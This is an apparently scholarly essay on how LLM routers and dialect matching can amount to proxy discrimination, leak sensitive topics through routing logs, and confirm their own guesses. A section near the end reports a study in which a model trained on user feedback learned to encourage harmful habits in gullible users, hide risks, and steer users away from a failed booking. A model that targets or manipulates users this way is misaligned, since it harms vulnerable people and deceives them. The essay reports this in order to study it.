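Most models don't match the user's dialect. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how far replies move towards the user's variety of English, on a scale where 0 means not at all and 1 means the replies differ as much as the requests do. Five deployed chatbots scored between 0.09 and 0.21 for British spelling but at most 0.01 for African American English. Nigerian Pidgin was an exception, at 0.12 to 0.50.

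Training contributes to the difference. Kou and colleagues compared models from ten open series before and after DPO. After adjusting for reply length and how likely each reply was to begin with, they found that DPO favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singaporean English in all ten series. The effect was small, and DPO also made replies more standard for nearly everyone, so an audit of replies alone would have missed it.

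It is also unclear how many people want replies in their own dialect. In *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers of several varieties of English said that replies using ordinary users' dialect features sounded informal or exaggerated. Raters in *Finding A Voice* (2025) preferred chatbots that spoke standard English to ones that used African American English, and they found the heaviest dialect the most offensive. The study suggests that people may be used to standard English from machines, and that poor imitation could explain part of the result.

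Matching a user's dialect is hard to get right. When Kou and colleagues trained a model on many examples of replies that matched the user's dialect, its answers to Singaporean users contained up to nine times as many dialect features as the users' own messages. It also began using dialect with people who wrote standard English. Adding examples that penalized both errors mostly solved the problem, but the researchers still think a dialect's speakers should decide whether a model replies in it.

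For some tasks, matching defeats the purpose. Zhou and colleagues found that models do not copy a user's spelling mistakes but tend to mirror weak organization and limited vocabulary. Someone who asks for help with a job application because their English is poor presumably wants a letter that is better written than their request.

The argument from register also covers only style. It could explain why Claude Opus used simpler words when answering questions written in Indian English, but not why its answers were wrong more often. Length is a harder case, because a shorter answer usually contains less. But a preference for brevity doesn't justify leaving out the warning that the dialect writer with the tight chest needs, which can be as short as "Call 999 if it doesn't ease with rest".

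## Can a router that never sees race or sex still sort people by them?

Koul's simulated router measured only the length of each question and had no information about anyone's race or first language, yet it tended to send versions written in dialect to weaker models. Whether this is discrimination by proxy depends on why length is useful to the router.

*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) sets two conditions for proxy discrimination. A neutral-looking practice must disproportionately harm a protected group, and the practice must be useful to the firm at least partly because of that disproportionate effect.

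### Three ways a cue can track a group

A firm may pick a proxy to hide its intentions. In redlining, the classic American example, financial firms refused to serve mostly Black neighbourhoods. A provider that didn't want to spend money on immigrants could do something similar by setting its router to send everyone who makes second-language errors to the cheapest model.

An algorithm can also use a proxy without anyone intending it. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer whose algorithm charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for Black Americans to have access to tests for BRCA variants, which are linked to certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to carry the variants, so the algorithm is in effect using genetic information. Similarly, a router would in effect be using Agnieszka from Leeds's background if it gave her more tables because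 people with Polish names tended to like them, since her name would predict her taste only through that background.

Other cues predict taste directly but are more common in one group. Someone who asks a chatbot to read its answers aloud probably doesn't want tables, which are hard to follow by ear. Many blind people make this request, but it predicts the preferences of a sighted person who is driving just as well. Routing on it is not proxy discrimination, even though it carries information about disability.

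One can tell a direct cue from a stand-in for a protected characteristic by adding that characteristic to the prediction and checking whether the cue still helps. Suppose half of all users are women, and 60 percent of women and 40 percent of men want detailed answers. One user in ten asks about knitting, and 90 percent of those users are women. Then 58 percent of people who ask about knitting want detail, compared with 49 percent of everyone else. But the figure is 60 percent among women and 40 percent among men, whether or not they ask about knitting, so knitting adds nothing to the prediction once sex is included. A request to read answers aloud is a more direct cue, because it would still predict a dislike of tables among sighted people.

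By this test, question length is probably a direct cue in Koul's router, since short questions may well be easier on average within any one dialect. The result may still be harmful. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey of routing methods, warns that routing to save money could give some groups worse answers even if no single decision is meant to do so.

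The test also assumes that everyone agrees on what belongs to the trait and what is only a proxy for it. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article, argues that no such agreement exists. American courts have treated ancestry and place of residence as proxies for race, but not hairstyles strongly associated with race. The article concludes that deciding what counts as a proxy is a political and moral choice, which programmers now often make by intuition.

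### Why deleting the label does not help

Leaving protected characteristics out of the data is called fairness through unawareness. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) explains that this fails because other features contain the same information. A browsing history or the name on a CV can reveal a person's sex. A router that reads messages has no label to delete, and it can't do its job without the language that carries the information.

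Deleting the obvious cues doesn't solve the problem either. Prince and Schwarcz argue that if a trait helps predict an algorithm's target, and no other data directly captures why, the algorithm will use less obvious proxies for the trait. A router without access to Agnieszka's name might instead use a question about pierogi or a missing "the".

Koul also tested the router on 37,704 sentences by learners of English, each paired with a corrected version. In about 95 percent of pairs, the router sent both versions to the same level of model. It sent the learner's version to a weaker model than the corrected version in 1,272 pairs and to a stronger one in 474. As with the dialects, the cause was missing small words, such as articles and prepositions.

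When Koul replaced length with a standard formula for reading difficulty, the result reversed. The router now sent 1,147 learner sentences to a weaker model and 2,194 to a stronger one, because errors and missing punctuation made them look more complex. A provider could choose between these measures for purely technical reasons without knowing that the choice changed which group got the stronger model.

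### How a cluster becomes a proxy

Clusters of users can carry the same kind of information. Suppose 10 percent of users write in dialect, and 80 percent of them like short answers, compared with 40 percent of everyone else. If a developer clusters users only by their choices, 18 percent of the short-answer cluster will write in dialect, and fewer than 4 percent of the long-answer cluster will. Nobody planned this, and the developer's records may label the short-answer cluster only as "cluster 2".

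*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) separates proxy capacity, how well a variable could reveal a trait, from proxy use. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) counts a variable as used only if it causally influences the decision. Cluster 2 has some proxy capacity from the start. But if the provider only shortens answers for people whose own choices put them in the cluster, it is acting on their taste.

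That changes if the router starts placing new users in cluster 2 because they write in dialect. It also changes if the provider uses the cluster for something else, such as moving everyone in it to a cheaper model because short answers seem easy to write. This would give the cheaper model to 80 percent of dialect writers and 40 percent of other users.

### Wording associated with women and men

Van Koevering and Field (2026) found in *It's How You Ask* that the rest of a request's wording matters more than names, which a provider might remove as a precaution because they are an obvious sign of a user's sex. They took 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters and had GPT-4 write two versions of each, one with more and one with fewer of the features that linguists associate with women, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "lovely", and "we" instead of "I". One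 request began "Let's compose an email together" in the first version and "Compose an email" in the second.

Across four models, wording associated with women generally led to less formal, more readable answers, most clearly in emails and job applications. GPT-4's emails were also shorter. Further tests on GPT-4 suggest that it was not simply copying the user's style. The complexity of a request explained at most 34 percent of the variation in the complexity of the answer. Requests with wording associated with women contained at least seven times as many politeness markers, but the answers were equally polite.

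Van Koevering and Field then added an instruction to sign off with a common man's or woman's name. The names had no significant effect on the answers, while the effect of wording was about as large as before.

The researchers also probed the activations of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. One probe identified the version of the request with 98.8 percent accuracy, and another identified whether the name was a man's or a woman's with 71.7 percent accuracy. Both probes worked best at the same layer, and the researchers suggest that the model may use wording as a stand-in for gender.

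The evidence that the model infers a user's sex from their wording is weak. Researchers found that information from wording and information from names occupy "largely orthogonal subspaces" of the layer, meaning they are mostly separate. If the model inferred from "maybe" that the user was a woman, wording and names should affect the activations in similar ways. The results fit a model that responds to the tone of a request without guessing anyone's sex. People who write this way get plainer answers whether or not the model infers their sex.

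The experiment probably overstates the effect on real users, because the rewritten requests were full of these features. In the real prompts the researchers checked, hedges such as "maybe" appeared about 5 percent of the time and tag questions such as "isn't it?" less than 1 percent. They report that women use tag questions about twice as often as men, but one of the two studies they cite analysed the dialogue of a superhero film. Even if the figure is right, one tag question raises the probability that a user is a woman only from 50 to 67 percent. A plainer email may also be better, though a less formal job application could lose someone an interview.

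### Measuring proxy power

One way to measure what a system's output reveals is to try to predict the user's group from it. *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (2025) trained classifiers to guess a library user's race or ethnicity from the answers of six language models. The only statistically significant result was 18.6 percent accuracy, compared with 16.7 percent for random guessing among six groups.

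An auditor could do the same with routes, but accuracy can miss large differences between clusters. In the example with cluster 2, the best guess about any user is that they don't write in dialect. That guess is right 90 percent of the time whether or not the auditor knows the cluster, even though dialect writers are five times as common in one cluster as in the other.

Matched prompts, like Koul's, keep the question the same and change only the cue, so they can show that the cue changed the route. But they miss differences in what people ask about. If a router sorts by topic, and mostly women ask about menopause, rewriting the same question in two styles won't reveal that the router separates women from men.

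Jin and colleagues use matched prompts to estimate the effect of the background that a model infers. If B is the inferred background and Y is the answer, there is an effect when

$$P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(B=b_0)) \neq P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(B=b_1))$$

Here do(B = b) means setting the inferred background to b while leaving everything else unchanged. The researchers couldn't change B inside the model, so they rewrote each prompt in the style of another background, kept the meaning the same, and tested whether the answers to the two versions differed by more than chance would explain.

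All seven models that Jin and colleagues tested gave different answers when a prompt used British rather than American words. In another test, the models wrote essays from 518 exam tasks in standard English, African American English and learners' English. Jin and colleagues report a difference in essay quality only for Alpaca, an early open model. But five of the other six models also differed by their own threshold for significance, and not all in the same direction.

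The method assumes that wording affects the answer only through its meaning and the background it suggests, so it can't rule out that a model misread the dialect. The rewriting can also change the meaning. One essay task included an instruction to use specific reasons, but GPT-4's version in African American English left out that instruction and included the question "Why you say that?" A worse essay could then result from the change in the task.

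### Testing for proxy capacity

Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test that looks for the most revealing value of a feature instead of an average. Sharma works at the online lender Upstart and has lending in mind, but the test also applies to routes. For each value, the auditor calculates what share of the people with that value belong to the group. The feature fails if any share reaches

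$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}$$

where π is the group's share of all users and B sets how strong the evidence must be. At B = 3, a feature fails if some value is at least three times as common inside the group as outside it. For the dialect writers, who are 10 percent of users, T is then 25 percent. Cluster 2 passes, because only 18 percent of its members write in dialect.

The threshold depends on the group's size because a fixed one would protect small groups less. Under a fixed threshold of 95 percent, a feature would fail only if 95 percent of the people with some value of it belonged to the group. For a group that makes up half the population, that value would have to be 19 times as common inside the group as outside it. For a group that makes up 3 percent, it would have to be 614 times as common.

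Checking the value of a feature that best predicts group membership catches proxies that averages miss. In one simulation, 1 percent of people had a certain value, and 92 percent of them belonged to the group, but the correlation between the feature and the group was only 0.19. An expression that few users write, nearly all of them from one community, would give a router a similar proxy.

Sharma's test checks one feature at a time, so it can pass a set of weak cues that together reveal the group. It also measures how much a feature could reveal, not whether the router uses it that way, and each firm chooses its own B. For language models, Sharma suggests running a classifier on the whole prompt and rewriting any prompt that reveals too much, perhaps into standard English. But researchers have done little to check whether this preserves the meaning, and the essay task shows how rewriting can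 fail.

### What removing a proxy costs

Sharma also measured how much accuracy a model loses without a proxy. The model used census data to predict which Californians earned more than $50,000. Education failed the test at B = 3 because 29 percent of people without a high school diploma belonged to the census category "some other race", compared with 12 percent of everyone. The model gave a random high earner a higher score than a random lower earner 89.6 percent of the time with education and 88.7 percent of the time without it.

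Sharma could use the rest of each person's data to adjust their education value so that it revealed less about race, instead of deleting it. One version cut the strength of the evidence from 3.2 to 1.5 and kept about three quarters of the accuracy that education had added.

The loss was small because the other data could largely replace education. In simulations where the proxy contained more information that the other data lacked, the loss from removing it was 4 to 5 percentage points on the same measure.

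The effect of removing a cue from a router depends on whether the cue indicates a preference directly or only through group membership. In the earlier example with groups A and B, ignoring the group slightly raised misrouting overall but helped people in A who wanted plain answers. Removing a direct cue can hurt the people the rule is meant to protect. If a provider deleted requests to read answers aloud because they reveal blindness, blind users would get more tables, which are hard to follow by ear.

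### A cap on proxy power

In *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, Fagan (2025) would allow some proxies but limit their total influence. This influence, which Fagan calls proxy power, is how much of an outcome a protected characteristic explains indirectly through a model's variables. Suppose two lending models predict repayment equally well, but race indirectly explains 8 percent of the variation in one model's outcomes and 5 percent in the other's. Under this approach, the lender should use the second model. Fagan would ban a proxy outright only if it were a near-perfect substitute for the protected characteristic and other variables could serve the same purpose in the model.

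Because these measurements are imprecise, Fagan also suggests a cap, for example 5 percent. A firm whose model stayed under the cap could stop looking for a better one, and courts would ignore small differences between models below it. Lawmakers could raise or lower the cap as they learned more.

One of Fagan's measures of proxy power can score the worst proxies at zero. It compares how much of the outcome a model explains with and without race. If adding race raises the figure from 65 to 70 percent, proxy power is 5 percent. Fagan also describes a bank that predicts defaults perfectly from changes of surname and the number of joint accounts, which work only because they track divorce. Adding marital status to that model would explain nothing more, so the measured proxy power would be zero. Fagan's alternative combines each variable's correlation with the trait and its importance to the prediction.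 It would detect the bank's proxies, though Fagan warns that it can also be inaccurate.

A cap also requires a clear goal, because otherwise nobody can tell whether two models achieve it equally well. Fagan contrasts a target such as a 90 percent bar exam pass rate with Harvard's aim to "train future leaders". A provider that says its router finds the best answer for each user would have to specify whether "best" is measured by accuracy, predicted votes or cost per solved task. Fagan expects caps to work best in stable fields, but chatbots change much faster than mortgages.

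### What routing records reveal

A route can also reveal something about a user to people who never see the messages. Many companies connect to language models through a gateway, which passes on requests and keeps a log. Chen (2026), in *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, examined eleven gateways, routers and cloud platforms. At least six could record who sent each request and which model handled it without storing the text.

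Chen applied RouteLLM, an open router that chooses between a strong and a weak model, to 982,067 real requests. When half of ordinary requests went to the strong model, medical requests went there about 31 percentage points less often than other requests of similar length, not counting repeated prompts.

These differences add up over a user's history. Chen compared people whose requests were at least one-fifth medical with people who made no medical requests. Given one person from each group, each person's first 20 routes were enough to identify the frequent medical asker 71 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for message length alone. With a router that sorts by subject, the figure was 92 percent, though this is probably too high because that router's labels helped decide which messages Chen checked for medical content. Typed models could be similarly revealing, since each log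 entry would include the name of the model for the user's inferred type.

The 71 percent fell short of the 75 percent target Chen had set in advance. A language model assigned the medical labels and was right only about 70 percent of the time. People who often asked medical questions were also rare, so any long list of suspects would be mostly other people. Still, an employer that runs the gateway could try to identify employees who often ask about their health, while the employees think the company isn't recording their conversations.

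Chen tested several defences. Sending medical requests to the strong model as often as other requests of similar length closed the gap for single requests, provided the medical labels were accurate. On a benchmark, equalizing the rates lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points. But someone who saw 20 routes could still identify the frequent asker 60 percent of the time, down from 72 percent. Giving every user the strong model for exactly half of their requests hid the difference in totals, but someone with the full log could still identify the frequent asker 73 percent of the time, because the router still made every other choice. It would be safer not to store the model's name alongside the user's, but a provider that charges different prices for its models needs both for billing.

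## Can routing make its own guesses come true?

Providers use routing records to check their guesses and retrain their routers, but routing affects what those records contain. A wrong guess can therefore produce evidence that supports it, through any of four feedback loops. The provider sees ratings only for the model that answered. Some users who get poor answers leave. Others change how they write or what they want. Users and provider can also come to expect little of each other and make less effort.

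Economists know this problem from hiring. In Phelps's model the groups differ from the start, but Kenneth Arrow showed, as Fang and Moro explain, that employers' beliefs alone can create a difference between groups that begin equal. If employers think that few members of a group have trained for skilled work, they offer that group lower pay for such work. Its members then have less reason to train, so fewer do.

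### How a belief about a group becomes correct

Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, turned this idea into a model of promotion with four steps.

1. Workers decide whether to train for a demanding job. Training costs some people more than others, but the costs are spread the same way in both groups.
2. Employers see each worker's group and an imperfect test result, but not whether the worker trained.
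3. Employers gain by promoting trained workers and lose by promoting untrained ones. The fewer members of a group they believe have trained, the better the result they demand from that group.
4. Workers foresee this when they decide, and train only if it raises their chance of promotion enough to cover the cost.

A belief confirms itself when the share of workers who train equals the share employers expected:

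$$\pi = G\big(w\,[F_u(s) - F_q(s)]\big), \qquad s = s^*(\pi)$$

π is the share of the group that employers believe have trained, and s*(π) is the minimum test result they require given that belief. F_u(s) and F_q(s) are the probabilities that an untrained and a trained worker, respectively, score below s, and w is what the job is worth to a worker. G gives the share of workers whose training costs no more than the expected benefit. If several values of π solve the equation, employers can hold different beliefs about two identical groups and be right about both.

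Suppose the test has three possible results, which are pass, fail and unclear. Trained workers pass 40 percent of the time, untrained workers fail 80 percent of the time, and all other results are unclear. An employer loses four times as much by promoting an untrained worker as it gains by promoting a trained one, so it promotes only workers who are at least 80 percent likely to have trained. Workers' training costs are spread evenly between zero and the full value of the job.

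| | Employers believe 80% have trained | Employers believe 40% have trained |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone with an unclear result has trained | 92% | 67% |
| Do employers promote people with unclear results? | Yes | No |
| Trained workers' chance of promotion | 100% | 40% |
| Untrained workers' chance of promotion | 20% | 0% |
| Share of workers who train | 80% | 40% |

Both beliefs turn out to be correct. If employers start by guessing 50 percent, they reject workers with unclear results, 40 percent of workers train, and the employers conclude that their guess was too high.

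Workers and employers would both be better off if employers held the higher belief. But no single employer can bring that about, because workers train before they know which employer they will meet. Coate and Loury add that an employer who dealt only with its own workers, and understood the problem, would test its beliefs by trying different promotion standards. A provider is in a similar position because it deals with its own users.

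In routing, the counterpart of training is the effort a user puts into a question. Suppose the router sends the dialect writer to a simpler model. They paste in a tenancy agreement, ask which clauses are unusual, and get general advice about reading contracts. Next time they ask only for a recipe. The provider's records now show that dialect writers ask easy questions, even if that wasn't true when the router started. This happens only if users notice that more effort doesn't get them better answers, and respond by asking for less rather than trying another chatbot.

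Forcing employers to promote both groups at the same rate can discourage training in the group that employers doubt. In the example, suppose that group makes up a tenth of all workers. To match the other group's promotion rate of 84 percent, employers would have to promote many of its members who failed the test. Training would then make less difference to their chances of promotion, and the share who train would fall from 40 to 20 percent. A rule that gave each group equal access to a stronger model is less likely to backfire, because asking a hard question is more worthwhile when a strong model is sure to answer it.

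### Ratings for only one model

A wrong guess can also last because nobody tests it. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* that a deployed router gets feedback on the model it chose and none on the others. Their router tries models at random during training, but in use it always picks the model with the highest score. If 80 percent of dialect writers rate their short answers as good, the provider may think its guess was right, even though 90 percent might have rated long ones as good.

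Small groups are most at risk. Suppose 60 percent of a group prefer detailed answers. If the provider asks ten members, there is a 17 percent chance that fewer than half will say they prefer them. If it asks 100, the chance is under 2 percent. A provider with an unlucky sample might send the whole group to the plain model and never collect the ratings that would correct the mistake.

Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, study this problem in hiring. In their model, firms hire one worker at a time and share records of how well past hires did. Nobody is prejudiced, but firms don't know that the groups are equally skilled, so they judge each group by its own records. A few disappointing hires can make the minority look less skilled than it is. Firms then stop hiring from it, so they get no new evidence. Overestimating a group is less of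 a problem, because firms keep hiring its members and learn from the results.

If each firm sees one candidate from each group, firms eventually correct the mistake, because the majority candidate is sometimes so weak that the firm hires the minority candidate anyway and learns from it. With many majority candidates, one of them nearly always looks better than the minority candidate. Across 1,000 hires, about ten majority candidates for each minority candidate are enough to create a substantial risk that no firm hires from the minority after the initial sample. In routing, the danger comes from having little data about the minority to begin with. The majority can't crowd out the minority as it does in hiring, because every user gets an answer.

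Unequal data can also make the same label more reliable for one group than for another. *Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets* (Che, Kim and Zhong, 2019, preliminary draft) models a marketplace where sellers' quality changes and the platform can correct a rating only after a sale. If buyers favour one group, its bad sellers lose their good ratings sooner. A good rating is then a more reliable sign of quality in that group, which gives buyers a reason to keep favouring it, even though both groups are equally good and the rating system treats them alike. Something similar could happen to user profiles. People who get good answers may use a chatbot more, which would keep their profiles up to date, while the profiles of people who rarely use it go stale.

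### Random routing and who bears its cost

Komiyama and Noda's main remedy is to pay firms to hire from groups they know little about. For each candidate, the government estimates the highest skill the data make plausible and pays the firm the difference between that and its best guess. The payments shrink as firms learn more. The loss from passing over better candidates can grow in proportion to the number of hires without the payments, but grows roughly with the square root with them, so 100 times as many hires lead to about 10 times the loss. A cheaper version ends the payments once firms know enough about a group for ordinary hiring to keep correcting their estimates.

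They also analyse the Rooney Rule, which the National Football League introduced to make teams interview minority candidates for senior jobs. In the model, each firm interviews one candidate from each group. An interview reveals more about a person, so an underrated candidate can still win the job. But the rule can take interviews away from skilled majority candidates, and this continues after firms have learned to judge both groups. In simulations, dropping the rule after 100 hires led to better hiring than keeping it.

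A provider can gather missing evidence by occasionally routing users at random. It has more reason to do this than the firms in the model, which hire only once, so that others benefit from what they learn. But some users get worse answers as a result. Suppose 70 percent of a group want detailed answers and the provider sends a random 5 percent of the group's messages to the plain model. Then 3.5 percent of the group's messages get a worse match than usual and 1.5 percent get a better one.

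Experiments affect a larger share of messages from small groups. To collect 100 ratings of the plain model, a provider must reroute one message in 10,000 from a group that sends a million, but one in ten from a group that sends a thousand. The provider also shouldn't experiment on questions like the one about chest tightness, where a poor answer could be dangerous. But if it experiments only on recipes, it learns little about what people need from medical answers.

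Providers can also look for evidence without replacing the usual answer. *LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback* (2025) describes a router that learns from users' choices between two models' answers. The user still gets the usual answer but has to read a second one, which the provider has to pay for. The method in *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026) fills in missing ratings with predictions based partly on earlier data. Users do no extra work, but predictions from data with few minority users could repeat the original mistake.

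None of these methods can show how much effort people would make if they could rely on a better model. Someone who gets one excellent answer by chance has little reason to start asking harder questions. To find out, a provider would have to give some users the better model for months and tell them they have it.

### When misrouted users leave

A router's guess about a group can become more accurate because the router drives away the users it misroutes. Suppose 70 percent of a group want detailed answers, and the router sends everyone to a model that gives detailed answers. Each month, 5 percent of the well-matched users and 20 percent of the misrouted users leave.

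| Month | Want detail | Want plain answers | Share who want detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 700 | 300 | 70.0% |
| 1 | 665 | 240 | 73.5% |
| 2 | 632 | 192 | 76.7% |
| 12 | 378 | 21 | 94.8% |

Nobody's taste has changed. Average satisfaction among the remaining users would rise, although the group has lost three fifths of its members.

New users slow this process. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe the size of each group as

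$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t \, \nu(R_t) + b$$

where λ is the number of users, R is how badly the model serves them, ν(R) is the share who stay, and b is the number who join. If 70 people who want detail and 30 who want plain answers join the example group each month, it settles at 1,400 and 150 users. About 90 percent of its members then want detail, but the figure for newcomers is still 70 percent. A router that learns from existing users will therefore be too confident about new ones.

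This loop can also occur without a router. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a single model that at first served two equally large groups about equally well. By chance, it did slightly worse for one group, which shrank and so had less influence when the model was retrained. After 500 rounds, almost nobody from that group was left. A default model that starts as a fair compromise could drift towards one type in the same way.

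Their remedy is to train the model for the plausible mix of users it would serve worst, instead of for its current users on average. This gives more weight to people the model serves badly, and the developer doesn't need to know which group they belong to. In a test of text autocomplete with paid online workers, the method made minority users more satisfied. It can't protect a group that has already disappeared from the data.

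Equal treatment at each step may not prevent the decline. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) shows that some common fairness rules can make a group shrink faster if they equalize something other than what drives people to leave. If users leave because of poor answers, giving the detailed model to equal shares of two groups won't stop the group with more bad matches from losing more users. The departure rates in the example are invented, and none of these studies measured how many misrouted chatbot users leave.

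### When users change how they write or what they want

Users who stay may learn how to get a different model. Suppose 60 of 100 dialect writers prefer short answers and 40 prefer long ones, but the router gives them all short ones. If half of those who want long answers learn to get them by switching to standard English, 80 dialect writers remain, and 75 percent of them prefer short answers. Dialect now predicts preference better because the router gave people who wanted long answers a reason to stop writing in dialect. This is a prediction, and researchers did not observe it in the studies discussed here.

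Tastes can change too. Someone who always gets short answers may get used to them and find long ones tiring. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a similar loop for language models in general, which learn from people's preferences and also influence them. It cites experiments in which chatbots and writing assistants influenced people's opinions, though a taste for short answers may not change as easily as an opinion.

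A system that keeps learning can follow changes in taste. *COPE* (2026) trained a model with a continually updated profile for each user, then simulated a change in taste by replacing 128 users with 128 others while keeping the old profiles. The personalization score fell slightly and soon recovered. But the experiment imposed this change, whereas a router might cause one itself. If its short answers teach someone to like short answers, an updated profile will record the new taste accurately and make the router's original guess look right.

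### When both sides expect little

In Coate and Loury's model, only workers must invest. Craig and Fryer (2017), in *Complementary Bias*, assume that employers must invest too, for example by offering flexible hours. Workers can't be sure which employers have done so. They may avoid training because they expect a bad workplace, and employers may avoid improving the workplace because they expect few trained applicants.

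Pessimism on either side can keep both in this position. Craig and Fryer imagine that employers dropped their prejudices when the US Civil Rights Act took effect in 1964, but Black workers still expected hostility. The workers would still not train, and employers would then learn to expect less of them. In their model, policies aimed only at employers or only at workers fail.

Typed models also require effort from both providers and users. For example, a provider has to pay for a model that works well for people who write in a second language, and those users have to bring it difficult questions. If the provider improves the model without telling anyone, people who have given up on it won't notice. Craig and Fryer add that employers have less reason to invest in a small group when the cost is fixed. The cost of training a separate model is largely fixed, so providers could likewise have less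 reason to invest in small user types.

As a remedy, Craig and Fryer propose "investment insurance", in which the government uses imperfect evidence of who has invested to guarantee investors a return. They also point to two American job training schemes, Year Up and Per Scholas, which work with employers as well as trainees. In randomized trials, participants earned about 30 percent more than the control group, compared with an average gain of 9.3 percent for 207 other programmes. Craig and Fryer call this evidence preliminary, since the two schemes may differ from the rest in other ways. A provider could give users a similar guarantee by promising a second answer from a stronger model whenever the first one falls short.

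### Experiments with people

Laboratory experiments show that low expectations can outlast their original cause. In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab* (Dianat, Echenique and Yariv, 2021), participants played workers and firms in repeated rounds. Each worker was labelled green or purple. The worker decided whether to invest in a skill while the firm decided whether to hire them, and neither knew the other's choice. Given the payoffs, a firm did better by hiring when the chance that the worker had invested was above two thirds. Everyone could see how often workers of each colour had recently invested and been hired.

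At first, investing cost purple workers more. The researchers then made the costs equal, but purple workers still invested less and firms hired them less often. A subsidy for hiring purple workers almost eliminated the gap, which returned when the subsidy ended. Even a subsidy large enough that firms always did better by hiring had no lasting effect. Doubling the length of the subsidy helped somewhat, but a gap remained.

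The participants' stated beliefs help explain this. Firms hired purple workers because of the subsidy, without becoming much more confident that those workers had invested. Dianat and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which workers invested more after such a policy ended than while it lasted. In that experiment, as in Coate and Loury's model, workers who were sure to be hired had little reason to invest.

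Users' habits may therefore change slowly after a provider corrects a biased router. But chatbot users don't see statistics about how the system has treated people like them, so their expectations may depend more on their own experience.

### Systems that learn from user feedback

The evidence for chatbots is thinner. Deployed routers lack ratings for the models they don't call, but the effects on departures, effort and writing are inferences from theory and other settings. Researchers also rely heavily on simulation to study recommender systems because long experiments on real users are often not feasible, as *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) notes. It cites a simulation in which repeated retraining made a system favour popular items even more. Such results depend on how the simulated users behave. In *EchoTrace* (2026), for example, researchers choose what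 fraction of recommended items to add to each user's history and fill the rest with the user's real activity.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test with chatbots in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on positive and negative feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about harmful habits such as drug use. Most gave good ratings to sound advice, but some were "gameable", meaning they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the habit. The gameable users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

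Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It had no router and no instruction to sort users, but it learned from feedback alone to treat the two types differently. Good ratings from gameable users made the harmful answers look successful. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model scored about the same as before training.

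Another setting came closer to a self-confirming guess. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and the simulation assumed that those who tried it would enjoy it and rate the chatbot more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead. It got better ratings by changing what users did rather than serving the wishes they started with. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic.

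Similar harmful behaviour appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but all of these models are small and old by current standards, and no real users took part. The effect on gameable users persisted when their descriptions didn't call them gullible. This shows that a model can learn to target such people, but not how many real users would reward it for doing so.

Adding safety examples to the training data did little to stop the harmful advice, even when they made up three quarters of it. Using another model to remove harmful conversations worked better in some settings. But in a test where a booking tool failed, this filter stopped the chatbot from lying about having made the booking, and the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. Williams and colleagues expect separate models for individual users to make targeting worse. A preference-typed model could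 carry the same risk if its training group consisted mostly of people who reward bad advice, since few others would rate it down.

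## Is it wrong to treat a person by what similar people want?

A router can sort people accurately, without anyone disliking them, and still give them grounds for complaint. Philosophers disagree about what those grounds are, and three invented cases help show how their accounts differ. In each case, the router's guess is right for most people who send similar messages.

- **Brevity.** The router guesses from someone's dialect that they want short answers, and sends them to a model that gives short answers.
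- **Politics.** It guesses from someone's questions about hunting and church that they are conservative. The model it chooses leans their way on contested subjects such as gun control.
- **Medicine.** It guesses from someone's spelling that they left school early. To keep things simple, the model it chooses leaves out a drug's rare but serious side effect.

### Treating people as individuals

A common objection to stereotyping is that it fails to treat people as individuals. *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (Beeghly 2018) shows that the simplest version of this objection is too broad. For example, a five-year-old who has lost her mother in a supermarket does nothing wrong when she expects a stranger in uniform to help, even though she is judging the stranger by their apparent group.

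The legal scholar Frederick Schauer doubts that relying on sound generalizations is wrong. *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001), a draft chapter of his book on profiling, discusses a case from 1941 in which a bus forced a woman off the road at night. Only one company had a licence to run buses on that route, but the court wanted direct evidence that the bus was the company's and wouldn't let a jury consider her claim. Schauer sees this as a puzzle about generalizing rather than statistics. Insurers generalize about teenage drivers, and car buyers about second-hand dealers. A router that learns from a user's own choices also generalizes, from past choices to the next one. Stegenga's *The Natural Probability Theory of Stereotypes* reports a related view, held by some psychologists, that many stereotypes are fairly accurate and can make guesses about individuals more reliable.

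Schauer suggests that such judgements seem unjust partly because courts decide all or nothing. If a company is 80 percent likely to have caused $1,000 of damage, a statistician might award $800, but a court awards either $1,000 or nothing. Choosing between two typed models is similar, since anyone the guess doesn't fit gets entirely the wrong model. But a chatbot has more options than a court, such as answering briefly and offering to say more.

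The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen accepts the use of group information but asks what else the decision-maker should have considered. By his definition, as quoted by Beeghly, you treat someone as an individual if you consider all the relevant information you can reasonably get, statistical or not. In the brevity case, a provider fails this test if it ignores the user's past choices or doesn't ask when it easily could. But the test doesn't require a router to ignore dialect. It even implies that a router fails to treat people as individuals if it ignores their race when it is relevant and known.

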